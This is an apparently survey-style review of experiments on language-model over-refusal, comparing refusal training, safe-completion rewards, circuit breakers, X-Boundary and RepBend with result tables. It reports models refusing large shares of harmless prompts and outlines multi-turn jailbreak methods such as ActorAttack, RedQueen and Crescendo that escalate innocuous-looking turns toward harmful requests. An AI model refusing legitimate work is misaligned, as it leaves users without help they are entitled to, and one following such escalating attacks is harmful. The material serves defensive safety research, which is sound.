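Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested the effect of adding more refusals to a model's training data. They combined 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public training set, with 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples came from questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. GPT-3.5-turbo turned these questions into instructions and wrote safe responses, most of which were refusals. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures and found similar patterns in all three.

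Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples, or 2% to 5% of the data, were enough to make the models much less harmful. With 2,000, LLaMA 7B responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Over-refusal grew with the number of safety examples, so the last 1,000 examples probably harmed benign users more than they improved safety.

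The over-refusal did not show up in tests of general skill. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples scored 77.1 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and 79.3 on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), compared with 77.2 and 79.7 for the model trained with none. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the over-refusal arose partly because the safety data contained too few examples like those in XSTest.

They also found that models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on instructions did. In this case, relying on surface form made the models less safe. Developers who respond by adding more forms of harmful request give the model more surface features to associate with refusal.

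A narrow dataset can also cause refusals well outside its subject. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. Its refusal rate on political test prompts rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its rate of unsafe responses across a broader set of harms fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. However, the share of harmless XSTest prompts it refused rose from 2% to 74%, even though few XSTest prompts concern politics.

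Adding safety data does not always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K mathematics problems. Lower attack success rates generally came with more refusals on XSTest. With Aegis, one of the safety datasets, a small number of examples cut the attack success rate sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers thought the selected examples might cover too few kinds of risk, so that the model fitted those and missed the wider boundary between safe and unsafe requests.

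### Changing the wording of the refusal

The replies in the training data also affect over-refusal. In most safety datasets, each reply opens with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," and then explains why. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, suspected that the stock sentence encourages a model to rely on surface cues, because the same few words follow every kind of harmful prompt.

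They fine-tuned four base models (models without prior instruction training) on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. The versions differed only in the replies to the harmful requests. The table gives results for two of the models. A partial refusal of a harmless prompt counts as a refusal. The harmful requests come from MaliciousInstruct, which contains plain requests with no jailbreak.

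| Reply in the safety data | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful requests answered (%) | Mistral-7B: harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 61 | 2 | 51 | 0 |
| Stock refusal only | 52 | 2 | 44 | 1 |
| Reason only | 29 | 6 | 25 | 6 |
| Reason that names the requested act | 20 | 5 | 17 | 8 |

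Removing the stock sentence roughly halved over-refusal. Moving it to the end of the reply also lowered Llama's rate from 61% to 40%. Reasons that named the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") worked better than vague ones ("this kind of behavior is illegal"), presumably because naming the act made the model work out what the user was asking for.

The improvement came with a small loss of safety. The models trained on reasons alone answered more plain harmful requests, though they did about as well as the others on four jailbreak tests. Even the best version of Llama refused a fifth of XSTest's harmless prompts, so better replies don't remove the need for harmless examples.

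Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found no such improvement. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, pairing the harmful ones with fixed refusals, an instruction-tuned model's ordinary replies, or longer replies analysing why each request was harmful. These versions refused 9.2%, 8.0% and 9.6% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts respectively. The differences are negligible, since repeated scoring of the same replies varied by about one point. They also refused similar shares of XSTest's unsafe prompts (76.0%, 78.0% and 75.5%).

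The two studies' results probably differ because their models were not equally strict. Kim and Kim's Llama models answered 2% to 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, another standard set. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on fixed refusals gave harmful replies to 42%. It refused less overall, so better wording had less over-refusal to remove.

Both models became much less safe when Zhang and colleagues went on to train them on mathematics problems, but the one trained on analytical replies kept more of its refusals. Its refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 67.7% to 34.2%, while the rate for the model trained on fixed refusals fell from 60.6% to 16.2%.

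### Pairing harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes

Developers can weaken a misleading cue by including harmless prompts that contain it. The largest early attempt to do this was WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts and replies from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). It has four parts:

- direct harmful requests
- direct harmless requests that resemble harmful ones
- harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks
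- harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

The fourth part matters because jailbreaks have distinctive surface features, such as role-play or an opening disclaimer. A model trained on these features only in attacks may refuse a novelist who uses them to set up an innocent scene. To make the features realistic, the researchers extracted tactics from logs of real chatbot conversations and had other models combine them.

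Researchers mixed different amounts of the WildJailbreak dataset into a general training set. Safety improved gradually as the amount grew, and the model's general skill held up across more than 15 tests. Training on direct requests also improved the handling of disguised ones, and vice versa, but training on both gave the best protection. The researchers also left out parts of the dataset and found that the model needed all four to resist harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones.

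This result is consistent with Bianchi and colleagues' finding that over-refusal grew with the amount of safety data, because WildJailbreak includes harmless look-alikes as well as harmful requests. Later researchers have also trained on both. One recipe in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) alternates harmless prompts with the harmful prompts that are hardest for the model, and its tests include harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks.

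Xue and colleagues similarly used their cleaned prompts as harmless training data. Each cleaned prompt keeps most of the innocent wording of a harmful request, so it contains the cues that the model would otherwise learn to refuse. They trained the modified Llama-3-8B on the same refusals twice, once with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless data and once with only 248 cleaned prompts.

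| Test | Before safety training (%) | With Alpaca (%) | With cleaned prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals: Koala (ordinary questions) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refusals: harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Refusals: GSM8K mathematics | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refusals: SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Refusals: OR-Bench hard subset | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Attack success rate: SORRY-Bench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
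| Attack success rate: HEx-PHI | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The 248 cleaned prompts prevented far more over-refusal than 22,000 general ones. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the level before safety training, but this model refused more often than it had before that training on all five harmless tests, including a rise of 42 points on the hard subset of OR-Bench.

The Alpaca version is also a suspiciously weak baseline. It refused 96% of school mathematics problems, whereas the models of Bianchi and colleagues still answered general instructions after training on a similar mixture. The Alpaca version's training may have weighted refusals too heavily.

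A second experiment avoids this problem. Xue and colleagues trained the same model by reinforcement learning, with a fixed rule that rewarded safe replies. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the model refused no mathematics problems and only 2.1% of the database queries, but 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. With the cleaned prompts instead, it refused 57.1% of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

The cleaned prompts also left the model easier to attack, with an attack success rate of 25.3% on SORRY-Bench compared with 8.2% for the Alpaca version. Some of the drop in over-refusal may therefore come from a weaker defence, and the experiment doesn't show how much would remain if both versions were equally robust. Xue and colleagues counted both refusals and successful attacks by keyword, so a vague or evasive reply to a harmful request would count as a successful attack.

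### What it costs to cover the harmless cases

Harmless look-alikes have to be close to the harmful prompts to reduce needless refusals much. When Xue and colleagues replaced the cleaned prompts with the second-stage rewordings as harmless data, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. With the third-stage rewordings, they reached 60.3%. Alpaca, which the researchers had not tried to match to the harmful requests, had a similar rate of 57.2%.

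Each new category of harmful request needs its own set of harmless prompts that resemble it. Developers who add refusals about malware need harmless questions about antivirus software and system administration, because the questions they wrote for weapons or drugs won't keep the model from refusing harmless questions about malware. If they also add a new style of jailbreak, they need harmless prompts in that style. This work grows with each subject and jailbreak style, which weakens the main attraction of refusal training, that developers can extend it by adding examples.

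Automation makes the work cheaper but introduces errors. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o can miss subtle harmful intent or remove so much context that the prompt is no longer useful. They also keep a cleaned prompt only if GPT-4o answers it, so harmless prompts that GPT-4o wrongly refuses never enter the training data. As a result, the new model is not trained on some of the cases it is most likely to get wrong.

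*Mark, Don't Erase* describes a way to separate hazardous questions from ordinary ones by training on the hazardous questions themselves. The model learns to answer each one when a special marker is present and to refuse it when the marker is absent. According to the researchers, this makes the model base its refusal on the answer it would have given, and it again answered many of the virology questions that plain refusal training had made it refuse. But the model keeps the dangerous knowledge, so anyone who can insert the marker could presumably access it.

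### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

All these methods still sort requests into those the model should answer and those it should refuse. That works badly for dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a method that assesses the model's reply instead of the user's request, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025).

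Their main example concerns a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse by the usual method, for the electrical details needed to ignite one from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although the information requested was the same.

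Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example replies of three kinds: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail to a sensitive one, and a refusal with a reason and safer alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe. In the second stage, reinforcement learning scores each reply with

reward = helpfulness × safety

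where both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety measures how well the reply complies with OpenAI's written policy for the subject, and a severe violation scores 0. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of why the model can't do more or a suggestion of a safer route.

In an invented example, full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. The resulting rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general explanation. A bare refusal gets little reward even when it is safe, which discourages the model from refusing every request that contains a suspicious word.

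Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, and trained two versions of a smaller model that were meant to differ only in safety training. An automatic grader judged whether each reply was safe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer).

On dual-use prompts, GPT-5 gave safe replies 9 percentage points more often than o3, and its safe replies were more helpful. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so these gains can't all be attributed to safe-completion training. In the controlled pair, which is better evidence, safe-completion training also made replies to dual-use prompts safer, with a small but statistically significant gain in helpfulness. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point, because the model offered warnings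 or alternatives instead of just refusing.

The team also tested 620 prompts about biological risks, including harmless questions that sounded dangerous. In the controlled pair, both models were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training scored about 0.5 points higher for helpfulness. Among GPT-5's unsafe replies, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

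These scores can hide the help that legitimate users lose. On the pyrogen question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without numbers. A licensed fireworks technician would have got more from o3. The helpfulness average leaves out unsafe replies, so a full answer from o3 that broke the policy wouldn't raise its score.

Human reviewers compared the replies without that restriction. They judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with the model names hidden, and used their own judgement of what was safe. In the controlled pair, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

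So the method appears to have reduced the burden on benign users without weakening safety, at least on prompts like these. Yuan and colleagues didn't report refusal rates on XSTest or OR-Bench, which makes their results hard to compare with those of other defences. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) provides a more direct test, using sets of three prompts that keep the task roughly the same while the user's purpose changes from benign to dual-use to malicious.

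Safe-completion training also has a coverage problem. Each safety-related prompt in the training data needs a category, and each category needs a written policy defining which replies are safe. When developers add a new kind of harm, they have to decide how much detail a legitimate user may have, and the automatic grader has to apply that decision correctly. If the policy or the grader is too strict, training will push the model towards vague answers for everyone who asks about the subject.

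## Refusal training and circuit breakers trained on the same multi-turn attacks

The experiments described so far gave each strategy its own training data, so a difference in how they affected benign users could come from the data as easily as from the method. Lu and colleagues came closest to removing this problem by building the training sets for refusal training and circuit breaking from one collection of attacks and running the same tests on both. Circuit breaking reduced mathematics and coding performance less than refusal training did, and it was usually harder to attack, but both strategies made the models refuse about four to six times as many harmless prompts as before.

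### How the researchers built the comparison

The attacks spread a harmful goal over several messages that look innocent on their own. In one example, the attacker asks about the rules for handling mercury, then about its industrial uses, and finally for instructions for making a dangerous mercury compound. A model trained to refuse single harmful requests often misses these attacks.

Lu and colleagues used SafeMTData to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 in four ways. SafeMTData is a set of 1,680 dialogues in which a program called ActorAttack wrote the attacker's messages and the model refuses at the end. Supervised refusal training taught the models to reproduce the refusals. Preference training (DPO), gradient ascent and circuit breaking also needed harmful replies, so the team ran the attacks against another chat model, deepseek-chat, and kept the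 replies that a classifier judged harmful.

Refusal training and preference training also used two ordinary instruction examples for every attack example. None of the four methods used a dedicated set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the kind of data that limited over-refusal most in Xue and colleagues' experiments.

The two methods' training data only partly matched. The circuit breaker's data paired each harmful reply with a single-turn version of the request and also included the single-turn attacks from Zou and colleagues' original set, so it covered a wider range of harm than the refusal training data. Lu and colleagues otherwise kept Zou and colleagues' data, which would put XSTest in the circuit breaker's retain set and inflate its XSTest score.

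The team then attacked the models with ActorAttack, RedQueen and Crescendo. ActorAttack had also generated the training dialogues, so the models had already been trained on attacks in its style. RedQueen hides the harmful request behind a story about preventing a crime, and Crescendo escalates gradually, adapting each message to the model's last reply. These two are better tests of whether a defence works against attacks it wasn't trained on.

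### Attack success rates

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Lu and colleagues don't report the last column, which is a plain average of the other three.

| Model | Defence | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Mean (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 39.2 |
| | Refusal training | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| | Circuit breaking | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
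| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 76.0 | 39.5 | 62.0 | 59.2 |
| | Refusal training | 21.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| | Circuit breaking | 15.5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 70.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 53.2 |
| | Refusal training | 37.5 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 25.8 |
| | Circuit breaking | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.8 |

Circuit breaking had the lower attack success rate in seven of the nine comparisons and tied in one. It did worse only against Crescendo on Llama, by two percentage points. Every Crescendo rate is a multiple of two, which suggests the team ran only 50 conversations per model, so the gap may be a single conversation.

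The two defences are therefore closely matched on Llama, while circuit breaking is stronger on Qwen and especially on Mistral. If circuit breaking affects benign users less, that can't be because it is a weaker defence, at least against these attacks. On plain harmful requests from HarmBench, however, refusal training was stronger on Mistral, where the refusal-trained model complied with 7.1% of requests and the circuit-broken model with 13.3%. The defences differed by less than a percentage point on the other two models.

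### Refusals of harmless prompts

The next table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused. The means are again arithmetic.

| Model | Defence | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest | Mean (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 9.4 |
| | Refusal training | 27.2 | 42.3 | 22.0 | 57.3 | 37.2 |
| | Circuit breaking | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 34.8 |
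| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 6.0 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| | Refusal training | 46.0 | 57.7 | 29.3 | 53.7 | 46.7 |
| | Circuit breaking | 20.6 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 43.7 | 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.3 | 13.0 | 12.1 |
| | Refusal training | 53.6 | 42.0 | 29.3 | 58.7 | 45.9 |
| | Circuit breaking | 45.2 | 32.3 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 45.6 |

On average, circuit breaking caused far fewer refusals of benign prompts than refusal training on Qwen, slightly fewer on Llama and about the same number on Mistral. Which method did better depended on the test. On all three models, circuit breaking caused fewer refusals on XSTest, OKTest and PHTest but more on OR-Bench, by as much as 26 points on Mistral.

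The most likely reason is that OR-Bench's prompts were originally harmful, so they often stay close to a dangerous subject, while XSTest and OKTest depend more on alarming words in harmless contexts. A defence that acts on the activations for dangerous subjects should therefore do worse on OR-Bench, as the Confirm Labs researchers also found with the public Llama circuit breaker. Lu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

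Preference training refused fewer harmless prompts than either method, with means of 26.7% on Llama, 22.8% on Qwen and 30.5% on Mistral. It was also easier to attack than the circuit breaker on all three models, with mean attack success rates of 12.2%, 24.7% and 30.5%, so it may have refused fewer harmless prompts partly because it is a weaker defence. Gradient ascent varied widely between models, refusing 18.6% of the harmless prompts on Llama and 70.4% on Qwen.

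### Mathematics and coding

Refusal training lowered both GSM8K and HumanEval on every model, while circuit breaking left them nearly unchanged.

| Model | Defence | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 68.3 | 79.1 | 59.2 |
| | Refusal training | 68.2 | 76.2 | 54.3 |
| | Circuit breaking | 67.7 | 78.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 74.3 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| | Refusal training | 74.3 | 76.4 | 77.4 |
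| | Circuit breaking | 74.2 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 60.0 | 45.3 | 34.8 |
| | Refusal training | 58.9 | 41.6 | 27.4 |
| | Circuit breaking | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.5 |

After refusal training, Llama solved about eight fewer of HumanEval's 164 tasks, Qwen seven fewer and Mistral twelve fewer. Circuit breaking never reduced the number solved by more than two. The drops after refusal training are unlikely to be due to chance, since all three models come from different developers and all scored lower on both tests.

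However, the cause may be the training recipe rather than the refusals themselves. Refusal training used a learning rate 50 times that of preference training, so each step changed the weights much more. Preference training also teaches through the visible answers, yet no model lost more than two coding tasks. After preference training, GSM8K scores fell by 3.5 points on Llama and 2.1 on Mistral and rose slightly on Qwen.

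The loss also disappeared on Qwen2.5-14B-Chat, a larger model tested separately. After refusal training, its GSM8K score fell by only 0.3 points and it solved three more coding tasks. Mean over-refusal still rose from 4.8% to 47.2% with refusal training and to 47.8% with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking cut the mean attack success rate to 12%, while refusal training cut it only to 26%. The two defences have identical rates on XSTest (43.6%) and OKTest (51.33%) for this model. Separate training runs would rarely match so closely, so one of the rows may contain a copying error.

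### Adding a loss that separates harmless look-alikes

Lu and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to some boundary-safe prompts still lying among the harmful ones in the model's activations after every defence. Refusal training and circuit breaking both move the representations of harmful text, but neither trains the model to recognise where the harmful region ends, so harmless questions near the edge move too.

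Their remedy, X-Boundary, keeps the rerouting and retain losses of the circuit breaker and adds a third:

separation loss = max(0, cosine of the angle between r′ and b)

Here r′ is the activation of the model being trained, taken on a refusal of a harmful request, and b is the frozen model's activation on a helpful answer to a boundary-safe prompt. Like the rerouting loss, this loss reaches zero once the two activations it compares are at right angles.

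The formula uses refusals because Lu and colleagues expect the other two losses to push the activations of most harmful text towards those of refusals. Moving refusals away from harmless look-alikes should then move harmful text away too. But the refusals are also in the retain set, where a different loss holds them near their original activations, so the two losses can conflict.

The total is a weighted sum:

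total loss = α(1 − t/β) × (rerouting loss + separation loss) + α(t/β) × retain loss

On Llama, α is 10, β is 300 and training lasts 180 steps. The weights start at 10 and 0 and end at 4 and 6, so training ends with more emphasis on repair than in the original circuit breaker. Lu and colleagues trained their own circuit breaker on the same schedule, so the schedule doesn't explain the difference between the two.

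For the boundary-safe examples, they drew 500 prompts from OR-Bench, removed any that overlapped with the test prompts, and had GPT-4o write helpful answers. A search on validation data then set the number of pairs at 500 for Llama, 200 for Mistral, 100 for Qwen2.5-7B and 50 for Qwen2.5-14B.

The team added the components one at a time. Each cell in the table gives the mean attack success rate over the same three attacks, then the mean over-refusal rate over the same four tests. Both are unweighted averages calculated from the team's results.

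| Training | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker, single-turn attacks only | 19.8 / 17.1 | 34.8 / 12.4 | 31.3 / 24.5 |
| With multi-turn attacks added | 9.0 / 34.8 | 11.0 / 31.0 | 12.8 / 45.6 |
| With boundary-safe pairs added | 8.5 / 19.8 | 12.8 / 19.4 | 19.2 / 28.2 |
| With the separation loss added (X-Boundary) | 9.2 / 14.8 | 13.7 / 11.9 | 14.5 / 19.8 |

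Training the circuit breaker on the multi-turn attacks made it much more robust, so it needed examples of these attacks to resist them well. As with refusal training, the extra coverage also increased over-refusal, which roughly doubled on every model.

Boundary-safe pairs then reduced over-refusal more than the separation loss did, accounting for about 75% of the total improvement over the circuit breaker on Llama, 60% on Qwen and 68% on Mistral. X-Boundary has much lower over-refusal than the refusal-trained models at a similar or lower attack success rate, but some of that gap comes from these pairs, which the refusal-trained models didn't receive. Developers could add the pairs to refusal training too, but Lu and colleagues didn't run that experiment.

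The new separation loss reduced refusals on two tests where the training pairs had helped little or not at all. On Qwen, the pairs cut refusals on OR-Bench from 34.0% to 6.3%, but refusals on XSTest only fell from 20.4% to 18.0%, and those on OKTest rose slightly. Lu and colleagues suggest that the pairs help most on tests written by language models, because a language model also wrote the pairs. With the separation loss, refusals fell to 10.4% on XSTest and 16.7% on OKTest. These two results are better evidence for X-Boundary than its OR-Bench score, since the training prompts came from OR-Bench.

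Using pairs without the separation loss can also weaken the defence. On Mistral, pairs alone raised RedQueen's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%, and adding the separation loss brought it back to 13.5%. When the team varied the number of pairs, more pairs generally lowered over-refusal but made multi-turn attacks more successful. With 500 pairs and no separation loss, the attack success rate was hardly lower than before the defence. This was not true of Llama, for which the search chose 500 pairs and attack success rates stayed low even without the loss. Developers can't fix over-refusal just by adding harmless examples, because the retain loss also protects some harmful text that resembles them.

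With X-Boundary, mean over-refusal was still higher than in the undefended models, by 5.4 points on Llama, 3.7 on Qwen and 7.7 on Mistral. Llama refused 28.7% of PHTest's harmless prompts, twice as many as without the defence. No general skill score fell by more than 0.7 points.

Circuit breaking did much worse on two small reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of text before they answer. Both were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output). On the Llama version, circuit breaking only lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 83.5% to 77.5%, so its low over-refusal there is little evidence of a good trade-off. Refusal training lowered the success rate to 44.5% but raised refusals on XSTest from 0.4% to 58.4%. X-Boundary lowered the success rate to 34.0%, with 2.4% refusals on XSTest. However, X-Boundary's over-refusal figures are the same for both reasoning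 models on all four tests, so at least one set is probably wrong.

### Whether the retain data matters more than the method

A comparison of two circuit breakers suggests that much of the over-refusal they cause depends on the harmless examples used in training. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares the public Llama circuit breaker with one trained in the paper's own setup, on data that included harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Averaged over eight attacks, the success rates were similar, at 8.0% against the public model and 8.6% against the paper's version. On harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, the public model complied with 52.4%, the paper's version with 89.2%, and the undefended model with 92.0%.

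This comparison is at nearly matched robustness, and it suggests that different training data can change the same method's over-refusal by more than 35 points. The test prompts also came from WildJailbreak, so the retrained model had an advantage on them. The two models scored about the same on XSTest.

The team's main purpose was to introduce representation bending (RepBend), a relative of circuit breaking. Its loss has four parts:

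loss = ½ × (change on safe text) − α × (change on unsafe text) − β × (similarity among unsafe activations) + γ × (change in word probabilities on safe prompts)

The first two parts of RepBend's loss measure how far activations move from the original model's. The third pushes activations on unsafe requests toward one direction, so that the model refuses consistently instead of producing random text. The fourth keeps the model's word choices on harmless prompts close to the original's. Circuit-breaker training stops pushing an activation once it is at right angles to the original, whereas RepBend's loss keeps falling as unsafe activations move further away.

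In tests by its developers, Yousefpour and colleagues, RepBend reduced the average attack success rate to 3.1% on Llama and 3.2% on Mistral, lower than every circuit breaker they tested. Compliance with harmless jailbreak-style prompts was 89.2% on Llama and 93.6% on Mistral, where the undefended model complied with all of them. The average score on eight capability tests fell by 1.2 points on Llama and 1.5 on Mistral. On Gemma2-2B, a smaller model, compliance with the harmless prompts fell further, from 98.8% to 82.8%. The developers acknowledge that the method can be sensitive to its settings, especially the loss weights, and that models trained with it sometimes produce gibberish.

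The XSTest scores are hard to use. Nearly all of them are multiples of 1/450, and XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so the scores probably count both safe prompts answered and unsafe prompts refused. If so, a model could refuse more safe prompts and keep its score by also refusing more unsafe ones.

### Whether independent tests agree

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, retrained several of these defences and compared them on the same three model families. They measured over-refusal on PHTest, the hard subset of OR-Bench, and FalseReject. They averaged the attack success rate over single-turn attacks, some with access to the model's weights and some without. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate, both as means of three runs.

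| Defence | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 / 40.3 | 18.1 / 15.1 | 46.1 / 13.5 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 5.2 / 55.9 | 6.3 / 56.8 | 16.9 / 59.7 |
| Circuit breaking | 7.5 / 45.2 | 16.9 / 15.6 | 9.3 / 37.5 |
| X-Boundary | 11.3 / 41.8 | 17.1 / 15.0 | 11.0 / 27.4 |
| RepBend | 5.5 / 76.0 | 7.9 / 64.9 | 4.0 / 81.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 8.6 / 25.4 | 17.1 / 14.8 | 12.2 / 21.0 |

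The Mistral results agree with Lu and colleagues that circuit breaking has an advantage over training on answers. The Mistral model trained with circuit breaking was harder to attack than the one given preference training, and it refused fewer harmless prompts. On Llama, circuit breaking also led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts, but it left the model slightly easier to attack, so neither defence is clearly better there. On Qwen, circuit breaking caused almost no extra refusals because it barely changed the attack success rate.

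Preference training over-refused less than circuit breaking on all three of Lu and colleagues' models, but more on all three of Zhang and colleagues' models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Mistral, preference training refused 74.8% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and circuit breaking refused 52.4%. Zhang and colleagues used no multi-turn attacks, while adding multi-turn data doubled the circuit breaker's over-refusal in Lu and colleagues' experiments. That could account for much of the difference, although the harder test prompts and a different training recipe may also have contributed.

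X-Boundary's benefit shrank as well. On Mistral it lowered over-refusal by 10 points compared with the circuit breaker but slightly raised the attack success rate. On Llama it lowered over-refusal by only about three points and lost nearly four points of robustness. RepBend did far worse than its developers reported, with the highest over-refusal in the table on every model. Its developers tested it on prompts that resembled its training data, but it is also sensitive to settings, so a version retrained by a rival team may not show how well it can perform. Its actual performance may lie between the two sets of results.

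Zhang and colleagues rank the defences by a single number:

trade-off score = λ × attack success rate + (1 − λ) × over-refusal rate

With λ set to 0.5, as in the paper, Qwen scores 31.6 with preference training, 16.2 with circuit breaking and 16.6 with no defence. Lower scores are better, so by this measure preference training is worse than no defence, although it cut the attack success rate by nearly two-thirds. With λ at 0.9, the same underlying rates give scores of 11.4, 16.7 and 17.8, and preference training is best. The ranking depends on the choice of λ, which is a value judgement, and on how hard the harmless prompts are, so the separate rates are more informative.

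The researchers suggest a λ of 0.7 to 0.9 for sensitive fields such as healthcare. This gives less weight to false refusals in a field where many legitimate questions sound dangerous.

### Why the harmless prompts look harmful to the model

Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary instructions using their activations. The classifiers were accurate at many layers. Their outputs for 100 over-refused prompts from OR-Bench were much like those for the malicious prompts. The team also converted Llama's intermediate activations into words. Ordinary instructions produced words such as "sure", malicious prompts produced words such as "sorry", and the OR-Bench prompts produced both kinds.

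This supports Lu and colleagues' account, but it doesn't show that the models can't tell the two apart. The classifiers learned from malicious prompts and plain instructions, which differ in subject as well as intent, so a classifier that had learned only to spot dangerous subjects would make the same mistakes. The mixture of "sure" and "sorry" suggests that the activations contain some information about intent, which better training might bring out.

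The team's own method averages the model's activations over 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and gives the harmful examples most similar to that average less weight in the rerouting loss, so they cause less disruption near harmless questions. It also places the opening of a harmful answer before each refusal in the retain set, which gives the model more context when it decides to refuse.

On Llama, the two changes lowered mean over-refusal from 46.6% to 26.3%, while the success rate of plain HarmBench requests stayed at about 11%. On Mistral, mean over-refusal fell from 36.5% to 21.0%, but the success rate of those requests rose from 11.3% to 22.7%. The researchers also compared several settings on the same benchmarks they used for these results, which probably favours their method over the others in the table.

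### What happens without multi-turn training data

Li, Li and colleagues (2026, *TRACE*) tested whether defences trained only on single-turn requests hold up in longer conversations. They trained each defence on the same 400 examples, each with a harmful request, a safe reply and a rejected reply, and tested it against seven multi-turn attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the arithmetic mean of the attack success rates was 59.9% for the undefended model, 60.3% after refusal training and 60.9% after X-Boundary, so neither defence helped. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that ActorAttack still succeeded 63% of the time on Qwen against a circuit breaker trained without multi-turn data.

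X-Boundary also reduced general skill more than refusal training did in this test. It lowered the model's MMLU score from 67.8 to 65.1 and its HellaSwag score from 79.1 to 77.6, whereas refusal training lowered each by less than half a point. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of this model for 2,000 steps, while Lu and colleagues trained small added matrices for 180 steps. Methods that act on activations therefore preserve skill under some training setups but not others. On Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3.5-9B, refusal training lowered MMLU scores more than X-Boundary did.

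TRACE trains the model's visible answers, but gives more weight to the words of a safe reply that lead towards a refusal, and lowers the probability of likely harmful words in the rejected reply. It reduced the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B to 27.1% without any multi-turn training data, and the MMLU score fell by 1.1 points. The model refused 17.2% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 5.5%. A gentler setting lowered that refusal rate to 12.2%, but 31.3% of attacks succeeded.

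## Restricting a chatbot to one task with few or many kinds of refusal example

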